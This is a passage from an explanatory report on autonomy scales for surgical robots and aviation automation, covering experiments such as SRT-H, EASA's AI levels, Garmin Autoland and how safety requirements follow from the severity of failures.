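| Monitoring | Surgeon | Surgeon and robot | Robot tracks each follicle, surgeon supervises |
| Generating | Surgeon | Planning software | Robot's software |
| Selecting | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Executing | Surgeon, through the robot | Robot | Robot |
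| Level by Yang and colleagues' definitions | 0 | 3, if close watching is allowed | 3 |
| LASR level | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The da Vinci robot is the simplest case. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and the instruments make the same movements inside the patient. The instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop.

TSolution One's level depends on the planning before the operation, when its software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy and the surgeon reviews it. The imagined milling robot from the earlier sections would be at Level 2, because the surgeon plans the cavity. The two robots could cut the same cavity in the same bone with the same amount of supervision, and their levels would differ only because of the planning.

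A strict reader might also put TSolution One at Level 2. Lee and colleagues require a Level 3 robot to keep monitoring its surroundings and update its strategy, but for TSolution One they mention only the tailored plan and the automatic milling.

ARTAS iX meets that requirement more clearly. According to its manufacturer, it tracks the follicles, adjusts when the patient moves and lines up its tool at the best angle for each follicle. But ARTAS iX is one of three robots whose makers advertise machine learning that doesn't appear in the FDA's summary documents, and Lee and colleagues didn't investigate why. A dependable grade would require testing whether the robot adjusts to movement, and by how much.

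The fourth step considers task complexity, which the autonomy level leaves out. On Nagy and Haidegger's five-level complexity scale, milling a planned cavity and extracting a visible follicle would probably both be Level 3, simple surgery. Dissecting an inflamed gallbladder would be at or near Level 5, and surgeons do that kind of work with the da Vinci robot, which is at the bottom of the autonomy scale. The robots with the highest autonomy levels are therefore doing some of the easier tasks.

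The two robots also differ in their surroundings and in the harm they can do. A clamped bone hardly moves, while a patient having hair harvested may turn their head, though the follicles are in plain view. If a follicle is cut badly, the patient loses one graft, but a bone-cutting robot that strays outside the planned cavity may damage a nerve. These differences don't affect the robots' grade, which is 3 for both.

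Yang and colleagues describe the range of tasks, environments, technology and risk in medical robotics as practically limitless, and warn that Level 3 can mean very different things for a surgical robot and a home-assistance robot. Lee and colleagues write that autonomy levels can't fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure, and suggest adding the surgical context in future work.

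### Where the scales disagree

Attanasio and colleagues put most commercial surgical robots at Level 0. So does *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review. Lee and colleagues put 86% of the robots they reviewed at Level 1. All three agree that the surgeon steers most of these machines, and differ only in how they number the levels. LASR, the scale Lee and colleagues use, reserves Level 0 for operations without a robot, so a robot that only filters out the surgeon's tremor is at Level 1. Comparing an older figure from one scale with a newer figure from the other could wrongly suggest that the whole industry had moved up a level.

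The disagreement about bone milling is more serious. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper about the future of the operating theatre, puts it at Level 4 because the robot removes bone in a programmed sequence under supervision. It also puts laser eye surgery there. This grading is based on how independently the machine acts, while Yang and colleagues reserve Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions. A robot following a plan that a surgeon has approved isn't making a medical decision, so Level 2 or 3 fits their definitions better.

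Descriptions can also become less accurate as writers repeat them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, repeats the figure of 6% for Level 3 robots and gives suturing and handling tissue as examples of their abilities. None of the three robots counted in that figure sutures. Readers could avoid all of these mistakes if writers named the scale and the function alongside the level.

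### STAR

Suturing robots exist in laboratories. In 2022, STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot from Johns Hopkins University, joined two ends of bowel in living pigs through keyhole cuts. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the robot operated on four pigs, and that it placed its needle and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. Bowel is soft and moves, so it was much harder to work on than clamped bone.

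The team made the task easier by preparing the tissue. According to New Atlas, medical staff marked it, and the robot followed a blueprint. The robot worked out possible plans for the stitches and an operator chose between them, which matches Yang and colleagues' definition of Level 3. They used an earlier STAR experiment as their example of Level 2 because the surgeon indicated where the stitches should go.

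### SRT-H

The next robot from Johns Hopkins used no markers. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a research version of the da Vinci robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of a pig's gallbladder. They tested it on eight gallbladders that had been removed from pigs and were not in its training data. The robot succeeded on all eight, and the paper reports no human intervention.

The software has two parts. A planner uses the camera images to generate an instruction in words, and a controller turns the instruction and the images into movements. If the planner detects a mistake, it replaces the normal instruction with a corrective one, such as to move the left gripper closer.

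The robot learned from more than 18,000 human demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, about 20 hours in all (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident but not clinicians themselves, steered the robot by hand. They deliberately started some demonstrations from a bad position so that the robot would learn to recover.

News reports often mention that the robot completed 17 tasks. Hansen and colleagues' list shows what they were:

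- It grasped the gallbladder once.
- It placed six clips, three on each tube.
- It made two cuts, one through each tube.
- It moved the instrument back to its starting position eight times.

Almost half of the tasks were therefore returns to the starting position so that someone could load a new clip or change the instrument. The last return needed no reloading, so each operation had seven pauses for human help. People changed the instruments, although ZME Science lists switching tools among the robot's own achievements. Whether the robot operated without people depends on whether such help counts.

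People also did the hardest part beforehand by clearing Calot's triangle, the hazardous area around the duct and artery. When collecting the training data, Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the gallbladders because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A spare robot arm held each gallbladder upright, a rack supported it and a clamp kept the bile in. In real operations, surgeons can't exclude patients because of abnormal anatomy, and they have to work while the patient breathes and bleeds.

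The *SRT-H* project page (2025) describes a test in which the team added red dye to imitate blood. The robot still performed well, although its training had not included this change. The dye changed how the tissue looked, but it didn't keep flowing as blood from a cut artery would.

The robot corrected itself about six times per operation on average, according to ZME Science. In one recorded case, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once and the planner redirected it to one. In other cases, it overshot the target, or the gripper missed the gallbladder. The robot was also slower than a human surgeon, The Robot Report notes, though Johns Hopkins considered the results comparable with an expert's.

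SRT-H is at Level 2 if clipping and cutting count as one task. If they count as a sequence, it is closer to Level 4, because the robot chooses each step and corrects its own errors without human approval. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by using the term "step-level autonomy".

### What eight successes can support

Eight successes out of eight is a success rate of 100%, but the true failure rate could still be high. Let *p* be the share of such operations in which the robot would fail in the long run. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

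(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 8, this gives about 31%. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time, since 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058. The true failure rate may be far lower than 31%, but eight trials are too few to show it.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
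| 299 | 1% |
| 998 | 0.3% |

A team would need 427 operations without a bile duct injury to show, with the same confidence, that a robot causes this injury in fewer than 0.7% of operations, the upper end of the range cited earlier for human surgery. It would need 998 to show that the rate is below the lower end, 0.3%.

Counting tasks instead of operations gives a larger sample but doesn't lower the bound on the failure rate for a whole operation. Eight operations of 17 tasks make 136 successes, which lowers the bound to 2.2% per task. But a robot that fails at 2.2% of its tasks has only a 69% chance of completing all 17, so the bound for the whole operation is still 31%. The project page also notes that the chance of failure increases with the length of the procedure. Tasks on the same gallbladder aren't independent trials either, because an awkward duct makes all the clips on it harder to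 place.

The formula assumes that future operations resemble the ones in the trial, so it doesn't cover a living patient with an inflamed gallbladder, however many operations succeed on a rack. The result also depends on the definition of failure. The team doesn't count a missed grasp as a failure if the robot corrected it, which is reasonable if the miss did no damage.

Changing the equipment can also matter. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a simulator for testing surgical software. It compares simulated and real runs of a single-camera version of SRT-H on three of the tasks and nine further pig tissues. In some simulated failures, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube.

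### Appendix removal in living rabbits

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Seoul National University Hospital and the robotics company Rosota, describes the use of a learned system in living animals. The researchers attached small sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded surgeons operating by hand. The training data consisted of 849 demonstrations on four living rabbits, totalling 135 minutes.

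They then tested the system on four other rabbits in one day, with two general-purpose robot arms. One arm grasped and lifted the appendix, and the other cut it with an electrically heated instrument. In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the software and pressed a key to select the next phase: approach for the grasp, lift, approach for the cut, or cut. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

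| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Completed | Completed | Completed | Surgeon finished by hand |
| Time under software control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time the robot applied heat | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |

In the fourth rabbit, a joint safety limit stopped the arm during the handover, before the software could act. Yee and colleagues attribute the stop to the arm's controller, not the learned software. The distinction matters for improving the software, but the surgeon had to finish the operation whichever was at fault. With one failure in four trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 75%. Excluding the fourth rabbit leaves three successes in three trials and a bound of 63%, which is hardly better.

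All four rabbits survived the week of observation. While the software was in control, the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the entry point in the abdominal wall. The limit was 5 millimetres, and every breach on the day happened while a person was steering the arms.

This robot stays at Level 2 on the LASR scale because the surgeon chose each phase with a keypress and the robot carried it out. The team had wanted the software to recognise the phases itself, but its choice matched the surgeon's in only 24.6% of the control steps, because the camera images in the live operations differed too much from its training images.

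Letting the robot choose the phase as well would have raised its autonomy but made it worse at the operation, as an earlier experiment in a simulator shows. When given the correct phase, the robot lifted the appendix, reached the site and closed its jaws on the tissue without a safety violation in 13 of 16 runs. When software trained on surgical video chose the phase, the robot did so in only 4.

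The usual way of checking learned software also proved unreliable. Yee and colleagues measured how closely different versions of the program reproduced the surgeons' recorded movements. In one series, the match kept improving while the share of simulated runs with a safety violation rose from 6% to 69%, so a developer who chose the best match would have picked the most dangerous version.

The rabbit experiment looks less impressive than the gallbladder experiment if one compares only levels or success rates. But the rabbits were alive, and the robot made a cut that nobody could undo. Putting the environment and the human role next to the level makes the two easier to compare:

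| | SRT-H | Rabbit appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Pig gallbladders outside the body | Living rabbits |
| Work done by the robot | Six clips and two cuts | One grasp, lift and cut |
| Choice of next step | Robot | Surgeon |
| Other human work | Dissection, clips, instrument changes | Placing instruments, handing over control |
| Successes | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 |

### A camera assistant for a whole operation

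A robot can also work through an entire operation if its job is limited. In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a robot during complete kidney removals in living pigs. They report that the robot gave surgeons of different levels of experience a steadier and more useful view than a human assistant did.

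To point the camera, the robot has to recognise what the surgeon is doing. In tests on recorded kidney operations, its software identified the phase of the operation with 93.5% accuracy. It did worst on the surgeon's pauses, recognising only 74% of them, and some of the errors came when blood or smoke covered the view. Gao and colleagues expect little harm from this, because nobody is cutting during a pause. Identifying the smaller steps within each phase was harder, with an accuracy of 88.7% for the kidney operations and 61.9% on a public set of videos of prostate removal.

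Working through a longer operation is no reason to rate this robot above SRT-H. It doesn't cut anything, and a surgeon with a bad view can stop and wait for a better one. Lee and colleagues list automatic camera control among the features of Senhance, a commercial robot at Level 2.

All of these experiments used animals or animal organs. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. This can't be true of every robot above Level 1, because robots have milled patients' bones since 1992.

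## Grading aircraft automation

An airliner's autopilot has no official autonomy level. Regulators approve conventional automation (software that engineers write rule by rule) one function at a time. EASA has a scale of levels, but only for systems that use artificial intelligence.

### Conventional cockpit automation

The approval of a function such as automatic landing goes roughly as follows:

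1. The manufacturer defines what the function does and in which conditions.
2. Engineers work out what each possible failure would do to the aircraft.
3. The manufacturer shows through analysis, simulation and test flights that the function meets the rules.
4. The regulator approves the function, and the manufacturer writes its limits into the flight manual.
5. For some functions, such as landing in fog, the airline needs its own approval and its pilots need extra training.

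Limits on automation differ between functions on the same aircraft. The manual may set a minimum height for engaging the autopilot after take-off, and a crosswind limit that applies only to automatic landings. Pilots would still need to know each of these limits if the whole aircraft had a single automation grade.

Such a number would also be wrong for much of the flight, because the pilots' role depends on the *mode*, the rule that a piece of automation is following at the moment. In one mode the autopilot holds a compass heading that the pilots select, and in another it follows the whole route stored in the flight management system. A typical flight might include these changes:

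| Moment | Autopilot | Autothrottle | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Off | Sets take-off thrust | Steer by hand and decide whether to stop |
| Climb | Follows the stored route | Holds climb thrust | Check the route and set the altitude for levelling off |
| Turn ordered by a controller | Flies the selected heading | Holds climb thrust | Select each heading until they rejoin the route |
| Automatic approach | Follows the radio beam | Holds the approach speed | Watch, and decide at the decision height whether to land |
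| Abandoned approach | Climbs or disconnects, depending on the aircraft | Adds thrust | Watch the climb or fly it by hand |

When an air traffic controller orders a turn, the pilots move one step down the ALFUS scale of commands, from supplying a route to supplying autopilot settings, although the automation's capability has not changed.

A mode can also change without the pilots noticing. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. During the approach, the pilot selected a mode that made the autothrottle add thrust, then pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle switched to a mode that left the levers alone and didn't maintain speed. The speed fell to about 103 knots, well below the target of 137. US investigators concluded that the crew had unintentionally turned off automatic speed control,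 and faulted their handling of the descent and their monitoring of the speed. The autothrottle's switches were on throughout, so a list of the features in use wouldn't have shown that the pilots were responsible for the speed.

### EASA's levels for AI

EASA's AI levels are deliberately fixed for a given system and reflect the most that the system can do. In the 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA contrasts them with automation levels, which can vary between phases of an operation.

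The paper defines six levels, from 1A to 3B. EASA's description of its scale for the 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities includes a Level 0.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | The output has no link to a decision | Nobody | The person has no direct contact with the system |
| 1A, augmentation | Person | Person | Use the improved information |
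| 1B, assistance | Person, with support from the system | Person | Accept, change or ignore a proposal |
| 2A, cooperation | Person, or the system under the person's direction | System | Check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and system share the decisions | Person and system share the tasks | Intervene in every action |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | System | System | Override the system when safety requires it, after an alert |
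| 3B, non-supervised automation | System | System | Nothing during the operation |

A developer can find the level by asking these questions in order:

1. Does a person use the output directly? If nobody does, and the output has no link to a decision, the system is at Level 0.
2. Who decides? If the person decides and the system only improves the information, it is at 1A. If the system also helps the person choose between courses of action, it is at least at 1B.
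3. Who acts? If the system carries out the choice, it is at least at 2A.
4. Can the person and the system divide the work differently as they go along? If they can, and the system makes some decisions without approval, it is at least at 2B.
5. Can the person override any decision or action at any time? If not, the system is at least at 3A.
6. Is there a person, on board or elsewhere, who can respond? If not, the system is at 3B.

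In case of doubt, EASA wants developers to assume the higher level.

### Where the boundaries are unclear

It can be hard to tell whether a person uses the output directly. Suppose a neural network removes noise from weather radar data before ordinary software draws the storm on the pilots' screen. The pilots don't interact with the network, which suggests Level 0. But if the network removes a real storm cell, they may fly into it, so its output is linked to their decision. Under the rule for doubtful cases, the network should be graded 1A.

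The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A has a more serious problem. EASA's example of 1B is a system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm or correct. Suppose the system then tunes the radio itself. The paper allows automatic action at Level 1 and calls it irrelevant to the classification. Yet it also puts systems at 2A if they automatically carry out a person's decision, such as an assistant that sets up the aircraft for an approach. Tuning a radio and lowering the flaps differ in how much harm a mistake can do, but the person's role is the same.

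Level 2A is also broad, covering both systems that wait for the pilot's decision and systems that proceed unless the pilot objects, such as one that continues an automatic landing at the decision height. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale puts the first kind at Level 5 and the second at Level 6. If a distracted pilot doesn't respond, one 2A system could therefore wait while another proceeds.

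Levels 2A and 2B differ in how the pilot and the system divide the tasks. At 2A the division is set in advance for each phase of flight. For example, the system might manage only the speed during cruise, but also the flaps and thrust during the climb. At 2B the pilot and the system can change the division as they work, so they need to communicate and keep track of the same situation. EASA calls the latter "shared situation awareness", but adds that the machine has only a representation of the situation. The agency's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with a human pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew.

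The boundary between Levels 2B and 3A depends on when the person can override the system. At Level 2, the person must be able to intervene in every decision or action and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3A, the person oversees the operation and steps in after an alert, when safety requires it. A system that gives the pilot an override button but no time to use it does not meet the Level 2 definition in practice.

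### How EASA chooses what to grade

A developer might lower or raise a system's level by choosing a different unit of work to grade, as with the gallbladder robot. EASA limits this by using the tasks a person does with the system as the unit, and warns that dividing the system into smaller functions can make the level too high.

A landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean, for example, finds the runway in camera images and gives the pilot guidance. AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* (2024) describes it as a Level 1A system. The pilot's task is to land, and the software only helps with that. If the developers graded "recognising a runway in an image" as a separate task, the software would seem to decide and act unsupervised, and it might end up at 3B.

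If several levels apply to a system, it is assigned the highest. Lee and colleagues used the same rule for surgical robots, and it has the same drawback: a system that gives advice on nearly every flight and takes control once in ten years gets the level for taking control. The rule makes more sense for a regulator, who has to prepare for the most the system can do, than for a pilot, who needs to know what it is doing now.

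EASA based its scale on the four stages of automation described by Parasuraman and colleagues. A system that helps people acquire or analyse information is Level 1A, one that helps them make decisions is Level 1B, and one that acts automatically is Level 2 or 3. Because EASA assigns a single level, its scale omits the separate rating that Parasuraman and colleagues gave each stage.

### Software that has no level

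The scale formally covers AI but not conventional software, so a neural network that suggests a radio frequency has an AI level, while an automatic landing system made of hand-written rules does not. The *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the European partnership that modernises air traffic management, points out that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI.

It isn't obvious which software counts as AI. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines AI broadly as technology that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives people set. A conventional autopilot arguably fits this definition. The roadmap also counts statistical methods such as Bayesian estimation as AI, and aircraft navigation systems have used one form of Bayesian estimation, the Kalman filter, for decades.

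The 2024 concept paper avoids most of this difficulty by covering only machine learning, and it excludes models that keep learning after approval. EASA explains in the paper that it isn't targeting rule-based software it has already certified, and promises to define a boundary for each of the other techniques later.

Learned software needs different evidence from hand-written rules, but that has little to do with the pilot's role. A pilot supervising an automatic landing has to watch the same instruments and make the same decision at the same height with either kind of software.

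### Proposals for Level 3

The 2024 paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third edition, Issue 03, which also covers Level 3. According to EASA's announcement, the proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored knowledge. EASA took comments until 12 August.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. With *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With *delegated oversight*, a separate "operational oversight system" monitors the Level 3 system in place of a person. According to the post, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight.

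Delegated oversight may be hard to reconcile with that article, which requires natural persons to be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. EASA could argue that people exercise oversight through the limits they build into the second system. That would be a looser sense of oversight, since nobody could respond to a situation the designers hadn't thought of.

The benefit of adding an overseer also depends on how independent it is of the main system. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous error on one flight in 10,000, and the overseer misses one such error in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through on one flight in a million. But if both learned from similar images, and the overseer misses half of the main system's errors because the same haze confuses both, a dangerous error gets through on one flight in 20,000, half the rate with no overseer.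 Developers would need to show that the systems use different sensors, data or methods, and test them together on the hardest cases.

None of these documents is binding. The concept papers are guidance, although by 2023 EASA was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product. In November 2025, the agency responded to the AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wants them to cover the parts of aviation named in the Act first and to allow for extension to others. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain.

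The transfer of authority at Level 3 also raises a legal question about accountability, which the 2024 paper leaves open. EASA considers that accountability does not change at Levels 1 and 2, because a person oversees everything, but accepts that Level 3 will need further thought. If a 3B aircraft selects the wrong runway, there is no pilot whose decision an investigator could examine.

### An aid that suggests a diversion airport

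When a storm closes an airliner's destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. Many European airlines teach a method called FOR-DEC for such decisions, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. An AI aid could help with any of these steps, and its level depends on which ones it helps with.

| What the aid does | Level |
|---|---|
| Shows the weather, runway length and predicted fuel on arrival for each airport in range | 1A |
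| Ranks the airports by suitability, or proposes one | 1B |
| Loads the airport that the pilots choose and flies there through the autopilot | 2A |
| Works out the diversion with the pilots and takes over some of their tasks as they get busier | 2B |

An aid that does what its name suggests, and no more, is at 1B. The pilots choose the airport and carry out the diversion.

The difference between 1A and 1B is smaller than it looks. EASA counts organising information by a criterion as augmentation, so a list of airports sorted by flying time would be at 1A and one sorted by suitability at 1B. A tired crew may pick the top entry in either case. EASA also allows a 1B system to show only some of the possible options, so the pilots may never see an airport it leaves out.

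The criteria a decision aid uses matter as much as its level of automation. Suppose the crew need to divert because a passenger has had a stroke. One airport is 15 minutes away, but the nearest suitable hospital is another 90 minutes by road. A second airport is 35 minutes away, with a suitable hospital 10 minutes from it. The passenger would reach hospital in 105 minutes through the first airport and 45 through the second. An aid that considers only weather, fuel and flying time would rank the wrong airport first, and the pilots could correct it only if they knew what it had left out.

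The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations want a stricter rule than the one for 1B. They hold that AI should present options instead of directives and that pilots must always be able to override it, according to African Pilot (2026). This rule would allow a ranked list but might prohibit a message to divert to a particular airport, although EASA's definition puts both at 1B. Requiring that pilots always be able to override the AI would also rule out Level 3.

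### Landing when the pilot is incapacitated

Manufacturers are fitting more aircraft with systems that can change the flight path without crew input, in case the pilots become incapacitated. *ATM Consideration*, a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes these systems mainly as safety nets for emergencies.

The best-known example is Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in 2020 for a small propeller aircraft, the Piper M600. It works in these steps:

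1. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself when it detects that the pilot isn't responding.
2. The system chooses a runway by comparing the weather, terrain, runway length and remaining fuel.
3. It flies there while an automated voice informs air traffic controllers by radio and the screens tell the passengers what is happening.
4. It lands with the help of satellite navigation, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

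Garmin has confirmed one use of Autoland in a real emergency. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Autoland activated itself and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The automated voice told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and either pilot might still have become incapacitated.

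Autoland has no EASA level if it is conventional software, as automatic landing systems normally are. A machine-learning version would be at least Level 2, because it selects where to land and flies there. In the situation it was designed for, no pilot can override it, and the passengers aren't qualified to supervise. Controllers can clear other aircraft out of the way but can't fly this one from the ground. Unless someone can take control remotely, the machine-learning version belongs at Level 3B.

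The King Air's pilots could have switched the system off at any time, so their role on that flight was closer to 2A. But an AI level is static and reflects the system's full capability, so 3B would still be the right grade. It would also be more useful to a developer, because a developer can't assume the pilot will be conscious.

A single successful landing is weak evidence of reliability. By the calculation used for the surgical trials, one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The certification tests that Garmin and the aircraft manufacturers ran are stronger evidence.

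The grade for landing also leaves out a separate function, deciding when to take over. If an aircraft's only pilot collapses once in a million flights, a system that lands safely in nine out of ten such cases would save 0.9 aircraft per million flights on average. If it also activated by mistake on ten of those flights, and each mistake had a 1% chance of causing a crash, it would lose an average of 0.1 aircraft. With 1,000 mistaken activations, it would lose ten. These figures are invented, but they show why developers have to test the trigger as carefully as the landing, and why a healthy pilot needs an easy way to cancel the takeover.

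### A remotely supervised drone or cargo aircraft

Removing the pilot from the aircraft doesn't by itself raise its autonomy. A person who steers a drone with a joystick over a radio link does the same work as a pilot on board, with a poorer view. Suppose instead that a cargo aircraft flies its route by means of learned software. Its level could then vary with the arrangement on the ground:

- If one remote pilot watches the aircraft continuously and can intervene in every action, it is at Level 2.
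- If one person supervises five aircraft and responds to alerts, it is at 3A.
- If nobody is on duty during the flight, it is at 3B.

EASA's example of 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

An airline could therefore move the same aircraft from Level 2 to 3A by changing its staffing. The software might not need to change, but it would have to handle more by itself. Suppose the supervisor of five aircraft needs 30 seconds to read an alert and understand the situation. At 200 knots, the aircraft travels about 3 kilometres in that time. If another aircraft is 2 kilometres ahead, the software has to avoid it without help.

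Ending the flight also has different consequences for a drone and a cargo aircraft. A small drone over an empty field can stop its motors and descend by parachute. A cargo aircraft has to reach a runway, so its supervisor can't quickly make it safe. Both could be at 3A, so harm again has to be rated separately.

Nobody can override a drone while its radio link is down, which is also true of an aircraft at 3B, the highest level. If EASA applied that level's definition literally, nearly every drone flown by learned software would be at 3B, because any radio link can fail. The agency plans to refine the boundary between 3A and 3B, which the 2024 paper bases only on whether a person is involved in the operation. If a developer wrote the lost-link procedure as conventional software, which the scale doesn't cover, the aircraft could stay at 3A even though it sometimes flies alone.

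### The FAA and JARUS

The FAA doesn't use a ladder of AI levels like EASA's. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance starts from existing certification rules and recommends beginning with low-risk uses. It mainly distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in service. This distinction matters for certification because learning AI may no longer match what the regulator approved. EASA's 2024 guidance makes a similar distinction by excluding models that keep learning.

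The two agencies differ more in how they describe the human role. The FAA wants developers to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool, so that responsibility stays with people. In EASA's Level 2B, people and machines share goals and collaborate. This difference could affect design, since a pilot may expect a "teammate" to notice problems that a tool would miss. But the FAA still has to decide how much a pilot may rely on the tool, and EASA at least has named categories for that decision.

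The FAA's 2025 proposal for drone flights beyond the operator's sight bases the type of authorisation mainly on the operation's risk and scale, including the drone's weight and the number of people below. A highly automated drone over farmland could face lighter requirements than a simpler one over a city.

JARUS is a group of experts from national aviation authorities who draft common recommendations for drones. Its 2023 method for evaluating automation has six levels, which people apply to individual functions. The EASA levels in the last column are approximate matches.

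| JARUS level | Division of work | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | The person performs the function | None |
| 1, assisted operation | The machine supports the person | 1A or 1B |
| 2, task reduction | The machine does part of the work under the person's lead | 2A |
| 3, supervised automation | The machine performs the function while the person watches | 2A or 2B |
| 4, manage by exception | The machine performs the function and alerts the person to problems | 3A |
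| 5, full automation | The person can't intervene in real time | 3B |

The JARUS levels apply to any automation, whether or not it uses AI. A delivery drone with conventional software could be at Level 4 for following its route and Level 2 for loading and take-off, while it would have no EASA level. The JARUS scale is therefore better for describing what the crew do, and grading each function separately avoids giving one number to a whole aircraft. A later JARUS white paper, *Automation of the Airspace Environment*, covers automation of the airspace in which drones fly.

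JARUS assesses risk separately from these levels. Its risk assessment, known as SORA, starts with the people a drone could hit on the ground and the aircraft it could meet in the air. A Level 4 drone that inspects a remote pipeline therefore needs very different safety evidence from one that crosses a city centre.

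## Deriving safety requirements from the grade

An autonomy level describes who decides and who acts, but how reliable the system has to be depends on the harm it can do when it fails.

Systems at the same autonomy level can need different evidence. At EASA's Level 1B, the system makes a proposal and the pilots decide. One hypothetical aid at this level suggests a cruising altitude, and a poor suggestion wastes some fuel. Another recommends which engine to shut down after a failure. If the recommendation were wrong and the pilots followed it, a twin-engined aircraft would have no thrust, so this aid needs far stronger evidence than the first. In February 2015, without such an aid, the crew of a TransAsia Airways turboprop in Taipei made this mistake, shutting down the working engine after the other had lost power, and 43 people died.

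A system's autonomy level does not determine how much harm it can do. An unsupervised drone photographing an empty, fenced field has the highest level but can damage little besides itself, while a surgical robot at the lowest level can cut an artery if its arm jerks. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality and notes that even a 1A system could be safety critical.

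### From a failure to an assurance level

For an airliner, engineers derive the requirements in these steps:

1. List the ways a function can fail, including wrong outputs that nobody notices.
2. Work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it.
3. Give each failure condition a severity class.
4. Look up the highest probability that the rules allow for that class.
5. Assign an assurance level to the software and electronics that could cause the failure.

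| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
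| Minor | Slightly more work, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

These figures are for large airliners. For the smallest propeller aircraft, US guidance has accepted one in a million for a catastrophic condition.

A single function usually has failure conditions in several classes. If an automatic landing system disconnects at 500 feet with a clear warning, the pilots climb away and the effect is minor or major. If it drifts off the centreline at 50 feet in fog without a warning, the effect could be catastrophic. Any software that could cause the drift needs Level A, even if the disconnection is much more common.

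The severity class often depends on what engineers expect the pilots to do. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only major because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A failure is more severe if the supervisor can't respond in time, so a team that raises a system's autonomy has to repeat the severity assessment.

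### One in a billion

The limit for catastrophic conditions comes from the accident record. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one accident from system faults in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. The figure of 100 was rough, so the limit is partly a convention.

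Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by flying. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). For the 95% confidence used earlier for the surgical trials, this chance has to drop to 5%:

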